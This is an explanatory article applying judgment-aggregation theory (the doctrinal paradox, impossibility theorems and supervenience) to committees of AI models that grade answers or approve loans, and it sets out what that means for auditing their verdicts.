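# How an AI committee's judgments can differ from its members', and what that means for auditing

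## Committees of models and how they reach a verdict

An AI committee is a system that puts a question to its members, which are two or more AI models or several copies of one model, and combines their outputs into a single verdict. Developers use committees to grade other models' answers, research questions on which a single model might have a blind spot, and check a chatbot's statements against company rules.

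An auditor who wants to know why a committee of models reached a verdict will naturally begin with its members. Suppose the committee has approved a loan. The auditor gives the same application to each member separately and asks whether the lender should approve it, and every member answers no. This can happen even if the members answer exactly as they did the first time, the software that combines their outputs has no bug, and the committee would approve the loan again. Lawyers and philosophers worked out how this can happen in courts and other human groups well before anyone combined language models, and the explanation requires only simple counting. If it carries over to models, it matters to anyone who wants to trace a committee's verdict to a member, explain it by a member's reasons, certify the committee by testing its members one at a time, or decide who is responsible for the result.

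### Propositions, profiles and rules

Judgment aggregation, a field to which economists, philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists contribute, studies this problem. It deals with propositions, statements that are either true or false, such as "the applicant's income suffices". *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) sets out the standard vocabulary. An agenda is the set of logically connected propositions that a group has to judge, each together with its negation. A judgment set contains everything that one member, or the group, accepts and rejects on the agenda. It is complete if it includes a judgment on every proposition, and consistent if everything in it could be true at once. A profile lists all the members' judgment sets in one case.

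An aggregation rule is the procedure that turns a profile into the group's judgment set. List writes it as a function, J = F(J₁, …, Jₙ), where J₁ to Jₙ are the judgment sets of the n members and J is the group's. Under majority voting, J contains the propositions that more than n/2 members accept. Under a dictatorship, which is also an aggregation rule, F always returns the judgment set of one fixed member. List takes accepting a proposition to mean believing it. For models, we can use a weaker criterion and count a model as accepting a proposition when its output affirms it, since F works the same way whether or not models have beliefs.

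The definition covers more than formal ballots. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) also apply it to animal herds settling on a direction of travel and to combining inputs from several AI agents.

### How current committees combine their members

The simplest design is a majority vote. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lets a user have several models grade another model's answer. UK AISI's documentation page *Model Grading* gives the example of a panel of three, with one model each from Google, Anthropic and Meta. Each model grades the answer independently, and a grade wins only if more than half of the panel returns it. Inspect does not count a vote it cannot read, but it still requires a majority of the full panel, so unreadable votes can leave an answer without a score. Inspect also stores the individual votes,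 so an auditor can recover them later.

*SLMJury* (2026) applies nearly the same rule to panels of three small language models. Two matching votes decide the label, and if no label gets two, the verdict is "undefined". Because the separate verdicts of its five best judges were already on file, the study could form all ten possible panels without running any model again. With a rule this explicit, anyone can work out the verdict from the profile alone.

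Members can also confer before they decide. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had panels of three to seven judges decide which side of a debate was right, and compared independent voting with deliberation. For panels of language models, none of the methods significantly improved accuracy. In deliberating panels without diverse members, judges in a minority gave up correct starting positions more often than wrong ones. Members' judgments may therefore differ a good deal before and after a discussion, and an auditor has to know which set the committee's rule combined.

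Some committees combine their members' outputs without a vote. Perplexity, an AI search company, sells a feature called Model Council. Castellano's *What is Model Council?* describes how it runs each query through three models in parallel, for example one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Another model, the synthesiser, then reads all three outputs and writes one combined answer that indicates where the models agree and differ. Microsoft uses the same name for a feature of its Researcher agent, which runs a GPT model and a Claude model on the same question. Microsoft's version keeps both full reports and adds a summary of their agreements and differences, so it leaves most of the combining to the reader. Perplexity's version is a committee in the full sense because it combines the outputs itself, but its aggregation rule is whatever the synthesiser does with them. Nobody has written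 that rule down as a function, and the synthesiser might treat the same three outputs differently on a second run.

In other systems, the outputs of several models pass to a fixed rule, which decides the verdict. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a check of this kind for chatbot answers. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains that several models independently translate a user's question and the chatbot's answer into logical form. For instance, if an employee writes that they work full-time and have been with the company for 18 months, and the chatbot replies that they can take parental leave, the translation has two premises (full-time, 18 months) and one claim (eligible). The system measures what share of the models produced translations with the same meaning, and a threshold determines how much agreement is enough. A solver, a program that does formal logic without a language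 model, then tests the claim against the company's written policy. If the claim contradicts the policy, AWS instructs developers to rewrite or block the answer.

A rule can also give each member a veto. *HARP* (2026) describes an experimental banking system in which agents for policy, risk, fraud and compliance examine a transfer and pass their findings to a decision engine. The engine is instructed to reject the transfer if any agent recommends blocking it, or if there is a policy violation, a compliance issue, or a risk or fraud level of medium or above.

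A fixed rule can change many of a model's decisions. *Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) measured this for a single model with a rule-based controller on top, which is not a committee but isolates the rule's effect well. On 600 policy questions, the controller changed the model's decision 401 times. It turned 181 wrong decisions into right ones, turned 137 right decisions into wrong ones, and replaced one wrong decision with another 83 times. Someone who had tested only the model would therefore have mispredicted the system's output on about two thirds of the questions.

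### The contract case

In *The Many as One*, Kornhauser and Sager (2004) describe the classic example, in which a court of three judges hears a claim for breach of contract. Under legal doctrine, the court must find for the plaintiff if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant materially breached it. Judge X finds both a contract and a breach. Judge Y finds a breach but no contract, and Judge Z finds a contract but no breach.

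The court can vote issue by issue. Two of the three judges find a contract, two find a breach, and doctrine then requires the court to hold the defendant liable. Or the judges can vote directly on liability, and then only Judge X votes for it and the defendant wins. In most cases both methods lead to the same result. When they don't, the choice of method decides the case, which Kornhauser and Sager call the doctrinal paradox. Their earlier article, *The One and the Many* (1993), proposed that a court in this position should hold a "metavote" on which method to use. A committee of models normally doesn't hold such a vote, because its developer picked the method in advance.

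In List's now-standard terms, a premise-based rule takes a majority vote on each premise and derives the conclusion by logic, while a conclusion-based rule takes a majority vote on the conclusion alone.

The philosopher Philip Pettit saw that the problem extends far beyond courts and introduced the term "discursive dilemma" for the general case (Grossi and Pigozzi, 2012). Many writers use the two names interchangeably, though Mongin (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, argues that they refer to different problems. In List's account, the doctrinal paradox is two procedures giving different answers to the same question, while the discursive dilemma is a contradiction within the majority's own judgments. For example, a majority may find that there was a contract, a majority that it was breached, and a majority that the defendant is not liable,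 although no single judge holds all three views.

The same problem can arise when a committee of models returns numbers, such as risk scores or forecasts. Dietrich and List imagine three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, where the third figure must be the product of the other two. Each expert multiplies correctly. Yet the median estimates are 106 thousand euros per worker and 26 million workers, which makes 2,756 billion euros, while the median estimate of GDP is 2,900 billion. Using averages instead of medians does not remove the inconsistency.

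### A loan that every member would refuse

In the contract case, one judge favoured liability. The auditor's puzzle is more extreme because no member favours the verdict, and producing that result takes one more premise than the contract case had.

A lender has three models, M1, M2 and M3, judge a loan application. The agenda consists of four propositions and their negations: the applicant's identity is genuine and confirmed (p), the applicant's income suffices (q), the applicant has no undisclosed debt (s), and the lender should approve the loan (r). All three work under the same lending policy, which says that r holds if and only if p, q and s all hold. Their judgments are as follows.

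| | Identity confirmed (p) | Income suffices (q) | No undisclosed debt (s) | Approve the loan (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| M2 | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| M3 | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Votes for and against | 2–1 | 2–1 | 2–1 | 0–3 |
| Premise-based rule | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Conclusion-based rule | No judgment | No judgment | No judgment | Rejects |

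Each member is consistent, finding one condition unmet and therefore rejecting the loan. Under the premise-based rule, the committee nevertheless approves it, because each condition passes by 2 to 1 and the lending policy grants any loan that meets all three. Under the conclusion-based rule, the committee unanimously refuses the loan but makes no judgment on identity, income or debt, so it has no stated ground for the refusal. A majority vote on all four propositions would be worse than either rule, since the committee would accept all three conditions for the loan and still reject it.

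The example needs three premises, as a count of the judgments shows. The table has nine premise judgments. A member that rejects r must reject at least one premise, so at most six of the nine judgments can be acceptances if all three members reject r. Three majorities of 2 to 1 require exactly six. With three members and three premises, the puzzle therefore arises only if each member rejects exactly one premise and no two reject the same one. With two premises, it can't arise in a committee of any size, because n members who all reject the conclusion can accept premises at most n times in total, and two majorities require more than n acceptances. The contract case therefore had to include at least one judge who, like Judge X, accepted the conclusion.

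The weaker problem, an inconsistent set of majority judgments, has an exact test. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, proved that majority voting on each proposition avoids this problem in every case if and only if the constraint on the agenda can be written as a series of "or" statements with at most two parts each. The lending policy fails this test because it includes the statement "not p, or not q, or not s, or r", which has four parts and can't be broken down into shorter ones. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the difficulty extends well beyond majority voting.

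Given the same profile, a veto like the one in *HARP*'s banking system would refuse the loan, because every condition has one member against it. AWS's check counts agreement on whole translations, not on separate premises. If its translating models split in this pattern, each would produce a different translation, and no translation would have the support of more than a third of the models. With a threshold of one half, the check would then report an ambiguity instead of a verdict.

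The premise-based approval may still be correct. Suppose the applicant meets all three conditions. Then each member judged two premises correctly and one wrongly, and that one error led it to reject the loan. Because each member erred on a different premise, the majority was right on all three, and the lender correctly approved a loan that every model would have rejected. If instead the applicant is hiding a debt, M1 was right about it, but M2 and M3 outvoted M1, and the committee approved a bad loan that any member alone would have rejected.

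## Why a committee's view on a question need not follow its members' views on it

The loan committee approved an application that all three of its members would have refused. Such disagreement is not necessarily a problem for an auditor. If the committee always did the opposite of what its members recommended, the auditor could predict every verdict by asking the members about the loan and reversing their answer. The problem arises when the members' views on a question don't determine the committee's view on it, as happens under the premise-based rule. A group of theorems shows that few rules avoid this problem.

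### Supervenience and its two forms

The auditor needs a relation that philosophers call supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the usual definition, that properties of kind A supervene on properties of kind B if no two things can differ in A without also differing in B. In its example, a forger copies a painting molecule for molecule. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours as the original, so the colours supervene on the molecules, but the price does not, because the copy can still sell for much less.

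The word "cannot" means that supervenience covers cases that have not come up yet as well as past ones. An auditor might look through a thousand past cases and never find two loans with the same member votes but different committee verdicts. That would be evidence of supervenience but not proof, because a future pair of cases could still differ in this way.

In *Group Agency and Supervenience* (2010, first published as an article in 2006), List and Pettit distinguish two ways in which a group's judgments might supervene on its members' judgments. Under proposition-wise supervenience, the members' judgments on a proposition fix the group's judgment on that same proposition. Each proposition p has its own function f_p, which takes the n members' yes-or-no judgments on p and returns the group's judgment on p. The function can be any rule that uses only those judgments, even "adopt the opposite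 of member 2's judgment".

Under set-wise supervenience, the members' complete judgment sets determine the group's judgments, but the members' views on a single proposition may not determine the group's view on it. Proposition-wise supervenience requires that they do for every proposition. It implies set-wise supervenience, because the members' complete judgment sets include their judgments on each proposition. The converse is false, because the premise-based rule satisfies set-wise but not proposition-wise supervenience.

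### Two profiles with the same votes on the loan

We can compare two profiles for the loan committee, which judges identity (p), income (q), no undisclosed debt (s) and approval (r). In the first, from the loan example, each member rejects a different condition. In the second, all three members reject every condition and therefore the loan.

| | Votes on p | Votes on q | Votes on s | Votes on r | Committee's verdict on r |
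|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each member rejects a different condition | 2–1 | 2–1 | 2–1 | 0–3 | Accepts |
| Every member rejects every condition | 0–3 | 0–3 | 0–3 | 0–3 | Rejects |

Each member votes the same way on r in both profiles, but the premise-based rule accepts r in one and rejects it in the other. No function f_r of those votes alone can give both verdicts, so proposition-wise supervenience fails for this rule. Set-wise supervenience holds, because the two profiles differ in the members' judgments on p, q and s.

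Such pairs are rare in this committee, if we simply count profiles. A member's judgments on the three conditions determine its judgment on the loan, so each member has eight possible judgment sets, and in 343 of the 512 possible profiles all three members reject the loan. The committee approves it in only six of those 343, one for each way of assigning the three conditions to the three members who reject them. An auditor could easily see many unanimous refusals and conclude that they always lead to a refusal. (How often the six come up in practice depends on how the models' errors fall, which a count of profiles can't tell us.)

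Proposition-wise supervenience can fail even with only two premises. In the contract case, issue-by-issue voting made the defendant liable even though two judges voted against liability. If those two judges had each found neither a contract nor a breach, the votes on liability would have been the same, but the defendant would have won.

### The theorem of 2002

A developer might look for a better rule than the premise-based one. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) started the formal literature by proving that no rule can meet four conditions at once.

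Universal domain requires the rule to work for every possible profile of complete and consistent judgment sets. Collective rationality requires the committee's own judgment set to always be complete and consistent. Anonymity requires the result to stay the same if members swap judgment sets, so no member counts for more than another. Systematicity requires the committee's judgment on a proposition to depend only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. For example, if a two-thirds majority is enough to accept one proposition, it must be enough to accept any other.

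The theorem applies to any committee of two or more members whose agenda contains two logically separate propositions, P and Q, their conjunction "P and Q", and the negations of these. The proof relies on anonymity and systematicity, which together imply that the committee's verdict on a proposition depends only on how many members accept it. Two propositions accepted by the same number of members must therefore get the same verdict.

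If the number of members is even, half of them might accept P, Q and their conjunction while the other half reject all three. The conjunction and its negation then have the same number of votes. The committee has to accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which leaves its judgment set incomplete.

In a three-member committee that follows the pattern of the contract case, one member accepts both P and Q, one accepts only P, and one accepts only Q. P, Q and "not both P and Q" then have two votes each, so the committee must accept all three or none of them. Accepting all three is contradictory. If it accepts none, then by completeness it must reject P, reject Q and accept "P and Q", which is also contradictory. For a larger odd number of members, we can add pairs in which one member accepts P, Q and "P and Q" and the other rejects all three. Each pair adds one vote to P, to Q and to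 "not both P and Q", so their vote counts stay equal.

The proof applies to any voting threshold, not just a majority, and even to perverse rules on which a proposition passes if few enough members accept it. Every rule in use must violate at least one of the four conditions. The premise-based rule violates systematicity because it treats premises and conclusions differently. A dictatorship violates anonymity. The conclusion-based rule violates completeness because it makes no judgment on the premises.

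A committee also loses completeness if it requires large majorities. List and Pettit report that voting on each of k propositions is always consistent if acceptance requires more than (k − 1)/k of the votes, where a proposition and its negation count as one. The loan agenda has k = 4, so acceptance requires more than three quarters of the votes, which in a committee of three means all three members. Only the rejection of the loan gets that many votes, so the committee would refuse the application and have no view on identity, income or debt.

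Strictly speaking, the 2002 theorem does not cover the loan agenda, which contains a conjunction of three conditions but no conjunction of two. Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, prove a more general result that does cover it and that also drops anonymity. They require only that the agenda be "minimally connected", which involves two conditions. First, the agenda must contain a minimally inconsistent set of at least three propositions, meaning that the propositions contradict one another only when all are taken together. Second, it must contain a minimally inconsistent set, of any size, that becomes consistent when an even number of its members are negated. In the loan agenda, the set containing p, q, s and "not r" meets both conditions, since it is minimally inconsistent and negating p and q makes it consistent.

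On any minimally connected agenda, a rule that satisfies universal domain, collective rationality and systematicity must be a dictatorship or an inverse dictatorship, in which the committee always accepts the opposite of what one fixed member accepts. On the loan agenda, it must be a dictatorship. Under an inverse dictatorship, if the fixed member accepted the identity and income conditions but rejected the debt condition and the loan, the committee would approve the loan while rejecting two of its conditions, which violates collective rationality.

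### A veto rule keeps the committee proposition-wise

These theorems assume more than proposition-wise supervenience, so they are not a general proof that a consistent committee can't be proposition-wise. They assume systematicity, which combines independence (another name for proposition-wise supervenience) with neutrality, the requirement that every proposition be treated the same way. List and Pettit called systematicity "undeniably" demanding. The 2002 theorem does not exclude a rule that satisfies independence but uses a different function for each proposition.

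One such rule for the loan committee is to accept p, q, s or r only if every member accepts it, and to reject it otherwise. This is a veto rule, because any member can block a proposition. It satisfies independence, since the committee's judgment on each proposition depends only on the votes on that proposition. It is also consistent in every possible case. The committee accepts the loan exactly when every member does. Every member accepts the loan exactly when every member accepts all three conditions, and this is exactly when the committee accepts all three. The rule violates only neutrality, since accepting a proposition takes every member's vote, while rejecting it takes just one.

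An auditor of this committee could work out its verdict on the loan from the members' votes on the loan alone, and the committee would always adopt a view that its members held unanimously. But in the loan example, the committee would refuse the application and reject all three conditions, even though two of the three members accept each one. The applicant would receive three grounds for refusal, each of which most members think is wrong.

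The veto also makes the committee reject more good applicants. Suppose each member misjudges each condition 10% of the time and all errors are independent. A single model would then approve 73% of the applicants who meet all three conditions. A committee of three would approve 92% of them under the premise-based rule, but only 39% under the veto rule. The veto does better against bad applicants. If an applicant is hiding a debt but meets the other two conditions, the premise-based committee approves the loan about 2.6% of the time and the veto committee about 0.05% of the time. A bank that fears fraud much more than lost business might therefore choose the veto.

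### Why the loan committee has no better option

No proposition-wise rule avoids these drawbacks for the loan agenda, because its questions are logically linked in a way that gives whoever has power over one question power over another.

Suppose that the rule is proposition-wise and respects unanimity, and that some group of members can get identity accepted when everyone else rejects it. Now let all members accept income and the debt condition, while only this group accepts identity. The group therefore approves the loan and everyone else refuses it. The committee accepts income and the debt condition because every member does, and identity because this group does, so the lending policy requires it to approve the loan, even though only the group voted for it. Under a proposition-wise rule, the committee's verdict on the loan depends only on the votes on the loan, so this group can get a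 loan approved whenever its members vote for it and everyone else votes against it.

A similar profile shows that a group with the power to make the committee accept a condition can also make it reject one. Suppose the group accepts the identity condition and rejects the income condition, everyone else does the reverse, and all members accept the debt condition. Every member then refuses the loan, so the committee refuses it too. The committee also accepts the identity condition, because the group does, and the debt condition, because everyone does. It must therefore reject the income condition, which only the group rejected.

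In the loan agenda, rejecting one claim never requires accepting another. If an applicant fails one condition, the lender should refuse the loan, but it never follows that the applicant meets another condition. A voting rule can therefore make claims easier to reject than to accept, as the veto rule does.

For agendas with this structure, *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2013) proves that every proposition-wise rule that satisfies universal domain and collective rationality and respects unanimity is an oligarchy. Under an oligarchy, the committee adopts the judgment of a fixed group of members, the oligarchs, on any proposition where they all agree, and a default judgment where they disagree. *Consistent Judgement Aggregation* (Nehring and Puppe, 2007) identifies the default, which for the loan agenda is to reject everything. If there is one oligarch, the rule is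 a dictatorship, and if all members are oligarchs, it is the veto rule.

A developer who wants the loan committee to be proposition-wise and its members to count equally can therefore use only the veto rule. Adding members would not help. Another theorem in the same 2013 paper implies that, on this agenda, every proposition-wise rule lets a single member stop the committee from adopting a judgment set that all the others share, even if there are 999 others.

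### Agendas that rule out the veto

The veto rule works when the lender's policy demands every condition, but it can fail under other policies. Suppose the lender approves a loan if the applicant's identity is confirmed and either the income suffices or a guarantor has signed. M1 and M2 accept identity and income but find no guarantor, while M3 accepts identity and the guarantor but finds the income too low. All three approve the loan, so under the veto rule the committee approves it too. But the committee accepts only identity and rejects both income and the guarantor, so by its own judgments the loan does not meet the policy. The opposite rule, under which the committee accepts anything that at least one member accepts, can also fail. If M1 accepts only identity and M2 and M3 accept only income, the committee accepts both conditions, and the policy requires it to approve the loan. Yet it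 refuses because no member approves.

With the new "or", rejecting one proposition can force the committee to accept another. Once it has approved the loan and rejected income, it has to accept the guarantor. Chains of such forced judgments now link every position on the agenda to every other, a property that Nehring and Puppe call total blockedness, so a group that can force one judgment can force any of them. Dietrich and List proved in their 2005 paper that on such agendas independence and respect for unanimity together imply systematicity, and therefore neutrality, which the veto rule lacks.

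Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, showed how this produces a dictator. The committee as a whole can force any judgment. If a group that can force any judgment is divided in two, one part must be able to do so alone, because otherwise a three-way split like the one in the contract case would make the committee inconsistent. Dividing repeatedly leaves a single member who can force any judgment. The last step shows that the committee adopts this member's judgments whatever the others think. This step also requires that the agenda's logical constraints are not all parity constraints, which require only that an even or an odd number of certain propositions are true.

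Under their theorem, if an agenda is totally blocked and has constraints other than parity constraints, every rule that satisfies universal domain, collective rationality, independence and respect for unanimity is a dictatorship. If the agenda lacks one or both of these properties, a committee of three or more members can use a non-dictatorial rule that satisfies all four conditions.

Nehring and Puppe give a test for committees that judge several independent conditions and draw one conclusion from them. Anyone can apply it to a written policy, provided that the policy depends on every condition. The test counts how many combinations of met and unmet conditions lead to a yes and how many lead to a no. A non-dictatorial rule exists if and only if exactly one combination leads to a yes or exactly one leads to a no. The original lending policy passes because only one of its eight combinations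 leads to approval. The policy with the guarantor fails because three combinations lead to approval and five to refusal. Nehring and Puppe assume that the rule is monotone, meaning that extra votes for a proposition never turn the committee against it, and that the committee can reach every possible judgment set in some case.

The table shows what remains for a committee of three or more that respects unanimity and satisfies universal domain, collective rationality and independence.

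| What the committee judges | Proposition-wise rules that remain | Who proved it |
|---|---|---|
| Several conditions, and whether all of them hold | Oligarchies, including the veto rule | Dietrich and List, 2013 |
| Identity, income and guarantor, with approval for identity plus at least one of income and guarantor | Dictatorships, if the rule is monotone | Nehring and Puppe |
| Two conditions, whether both hold, and whether at least one holds | Dictatorships | Dokow and Holzman |
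| Which of each pair is better, among three or more options with no ties | Dictatorships | Dokow and Holzman |
| Two statements, and whether they are both true or both false | Parity rules, or only dictatorships if the rule is monotone | Dokow and Holzman; Nehring and Puppe |

The row on two conditions would apply to a lender that offers a large loan to applicants who meet both conditions and a small loan to those who meet at least one. The ranking row is a version of Kenneth Arrow's voting theorem, and it matters for AI committees that rank candidate answers. If the committee's preference between two answers depends only on how its members compare those two, and its ranking is always coherent, then the committee always adopts the same member's ranking.

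Under a parity rule, the committee accepts a proposition if an odd number of members, or of some fixed odd-sized group of them, accept it. Suppose three members judge two statements and whether they match, meaning that both are true or both are false. The first member accepts both statements and so accepts that they match. The second accepts only one statement and the third accepts only the other, so both deny that they match. The committee rejects each statement, which has two votes, and accepts that they match, which has one. Its judgments are consistent, but it rejects each statement because a second member accepted it. Dokow and Holzman call this way of avoiding dictatorship "narrow and unattractive", and it's hard to imagine a developer choosing it.

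These theorems also rely on respect for unanimity. Without it, a committee that refused every applicant on the same grounds would count as proposition-wise, since its verdict never changes while the votes stay the same. Filmus's *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* extends Dokow and Holzman's classification to rules that need not respect unanimity, and its main results are formalised in the proof checker Lean.

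### Set-wise supervenience needs a fixed rule

List and Pettit concluded that the judgments of a rational group must in general supervene set-wise on its members' judgments. (What follows from this about group minds is disputed, for instance in *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012).) The impossibility theorems above threaten proposition-wise supervenience, but no such theorem threatens the set-wise form, because any aggregation rule that is a function of the profile, including the premise-based rule, satisfies it by definition. *Group doxastic rationality need not supervene on individual rationality*, a reply to List and Pettit, explains this difference by analogy with Arrow's theorem, but also argues for empirical reasons to doubt even the set-wise form.

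By definition, set-wise supervenience holds only among cases that a committee decides by the same rule. In the loan example, the premise-based and conclusion-based rules gave opposite verdicts on the same profile. Even when two rules both lead to refusal, the grounds can differ. Under the veto rule the committee rejects all three conditions, while under a dictatorship of M1 it rejects only the one on debt. Across committees with different rules, the committee's judgments therefore supervene on the profile and the rule, not just on all the members' judgments taken together.

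## When the argument applies to a committee of models

The impossibility theorems show that under majority voting and many similar rules, some combinations of members' judgments produce an inconsistent or incomplete collective result, but they don't show how often such combinations occur. They also assume that each member has a single complete and consistent set of judgments, and that the same rule always combines these sets. A court fits these assumptions fairly closely, but a committee of language models may not, because a member can give different answers each time it is run, and the developer may have a synthesiser produce the final answer without a fixed rule.

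### Does a rule have to handle every profile?

In *Constructivist and Ecological Modeling of Group Rationality* (2012), a comment on List and Pettit's book *Group Agency*, the philosopher Gerald Gaus questions universal domain, the demand that a rule work for every possible profile. Gaus calls List and Pettit's approach constructivist because they work out in advance what a rational procedure must look like. Under the alternative, an "ecological" approach inspired by the economists Friedrich Hayek and Vernon Smith and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, a procedure is rational if it works well in the environment where people use it. On this view, a group doesn't need a rule that works for profiles it never encounters.

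List and Pettit wrote in 2002 that a procedure is hardly satisfactory if its success depends on which combination of views the members happen to hold. In *Group Agency*, they add that there is no good reason to expect those views to fall into a harmless pattern, even when the members are experts or have talked with each other.

Gaus's approach is easier to apply to models than to courts. A developer can run a committee on ten thousand old loan applications and count the conflicts, which no court could do with its judges. But the count is valid only under the conditions in which it was made. If the developer replaces one member with a newer version, or applicants learn what the models look for, someone has to count again. An auditor who needs a guarantee for every case still has to account for the theorems.

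### Members that line up on one dimension

Members can disagree a great deal without causing any conflict in the committee's judgments if their own judgments fit a pattern that *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) calls unidimensional alignment. They fit this pattern if we can put the members in a single row so that, for every proposition, those who accept it all stand to one side of those who reject it.

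Suppose M1 accepts all three conditions for a loan, M2 accepts identity and income but rejects the debt condition because of a possible hidden debt, and M3 accepts only identity. The three line up from lenient to strict. Majority voting on each proposition accepts identity and income and rejects the debt condition and the loan, which matches M2's judgments. When an odd number of members line up, the middle member is always in the majority on every proposition, so the committee adopts that member's judgment set, which is consistent. List compares the result to Duncan Black's median voter theorem.

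The members in the original loan example can't be lined up this way. For each of the three conditions, a different member is the only one against it. Each of these three members would have to stand at an end of the row, but a row has only two ends.

For numerical estimates, Dietrich and List show that the median is consistent under the same kind of alignment, where the estimates of each quantity steadily rise or fall along the row. The three economists in their example don't meet this condition because, when they are ordered from the highest to the lowest estimate of output per worker, their GDP estimates fall and then rise, from 2,900 to 2,756 to 3,393 billion euros.

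Some evidence suggests that models differ mainly in strictness. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three models marked individual assertions as pass or fail. Their disagreements reflected systematic differences in strictness, and Gemini 3.1 was the strictest. *Privacy Washing* (2026) had three models look for contradictions within companies' privacy policies. In one of its two collections, the Google model found a contradiction in 6.5% of the pairs of statements it judged, the Anthropic model in 13.0% and the OpenAI model in 16.4%.

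Majority voting would be safe if the models differed only in strictness. But these measures of strictness are averages, and alignment has to hold within each case. A model that is stricter overall can still accept an income statement that a more lenient model rejects, and in a committee of three, one or two such exceptions can cause a conflict.

### How often models would conflict

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how often a panel's majority judgments conflict when its models judge several premises and their conclusion. The available measurements cover separate questions, so any rate for linked questions is an estimate.

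The loan committee's judgments conflict only if a majority accepts each of the three conditions while a majority refuses the loan. This requires different members to be outvoted on different conditions. Members that make the same mistakes on the same cases don't produce this pattern, and language models share many of their mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, and the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

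Still, models often disagree. Kohli's nine models all agreed on only 319 of 1,000 items, though the sample was chosen to include many on which humans disagree. The three models in *Privacy Washing* agreed on 84% of pairs in one collection and 81% in the other.

To apply these figures to the loan example, take an applicant who meets all three conditions, and suppose each member judges each condition correctly 90% of the time, or 70% in a hard case. (Kohli's judges were right on 64% to 72% of items.) To model correlated errors, suppose the three members have a 39% chance of sharing one judgment, right or wrong, on each condition, and otherwise err independently. The table gives the chance that the committee accepts every condition by majority while most of its members refuse the loan.

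| Accuracy on each condition | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| 70% | 21.0% | 8.7% |

At 90% accuracy with correlated errors, the members split on 16% of single questions, close to what *Privacy Washing* found. The full puzzle, where all three members refuse but the premise-based rule approves, is much rarer, affecting about 1 in 300 such applicants if errors are independent and 1 in 1,400 if they are correlated.

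These numbers are rough, and they would be lower if a model that misreads one part of an application tends to misread the rest, because the same member would then be in the minority each time. The overall pattern is more reliable than the figures. Conflicts are uncommon in easy cases and roughly twice as common in hard ones, and shared errors make them less common but don't eliminate them.

Shared errors help avoid conflict, but they also remove most of the reason for having a committee. In the Colombian study, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. A developer who finds members with more varied errors gets a better committee but also more profiles like the one in the loan example.

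Discussion can also bring members into agreement. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had groups of three models discuss whether a conference should accept each of 100 papers, and every group reached a common score. When the models then rated the papers again separately, the result matched the agreed score exactly for 82 of the 100. Members who converge on a whole judgment set have no conflict left, but agreeing on one score per paper doesn't show that they agree on the reasons for it. Members can also lose important facts while reaching agreement. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that discussion between models lost up to 72% of the facts that mattered most to an issue.

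### Committees that may abstain

The theorems assume that a committee must judge every proposition, but many real committees don't have to. Such a committee stays consistent if it accepts a proposition only when more than (k − 1)/k of its members vote for it, where k is the number of propositions. Fewer than 1/k of the members then oppose each accepted proposition, so even if different members oppose each one, the opponents make up less than the whole committee. At least one member therefore accepts everything the committee accepts, and since that member's judgments are consistent, the committee's are too.

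The loan committee accepts an answer only if all three members vote for it, which leaves many questions undecided. If each member misjudges each condition 10% of the time, at least one of the committee's four questions stays undecided for 61% of applicants when errors are independent, and for 42% when they are correlated as above.

A larger committee needs less than unanimity, but it can accept every condition for a loan without approving the loan. Suppose that in a committee of five, one member rejects only the identity condition, another rejects only the income condition, and the other three accept everything. Four votes are enough for acceptance, so the committee accepts all three conditions. Only three members favour the loan itself, so the committee's judgments are consistent but leave the loan undecided. If the developer adds a program that infers approval from the accepted conditions,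 the committee is again using a premise-based rule, with a higher threshold for the premises.

*Privacy Washing* reports that, in one collection, a majority of the three judges confirmed 32 contradictions, but all three confirmed only 12. The choice of threshold created more uncertainty about the results than sampling error did.

Developers also build in abstention in other ways. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) uses five differently worded judges to decide whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. Three votes for eligibility are enough to label the patient eligible, unless any judge's answer is indecisive or unreadable. In that case the label is "undefined", however the other four vote.

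*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) measured a related trade-off with a panel of three judges that assessed whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or conflicts. In almost half of the cases where the panel wrongly took a side, two judges had outvoted one that reported the conflict. Letting the panel take a side only if no judge reported a conflict raised the share of conflicting cases it recognised from 77% to 89%, but lowered its accuracy on the clear cases from 78% to 67%. This is the closest available measurement of how aggregation affects a model panel's verdicts, but it covers one question at a time, so it can't show whether a panel's verdicts on the premises contradict its verdict on the conclusion.

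### Members that contradict themselves

List and Pettit assume that each member is consistent. This makes their theorem stronger, since a rule that fails for consistent members will also fail if we also allow inconsistent ones. List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, points out that the assumption also makes conflicts less likely.

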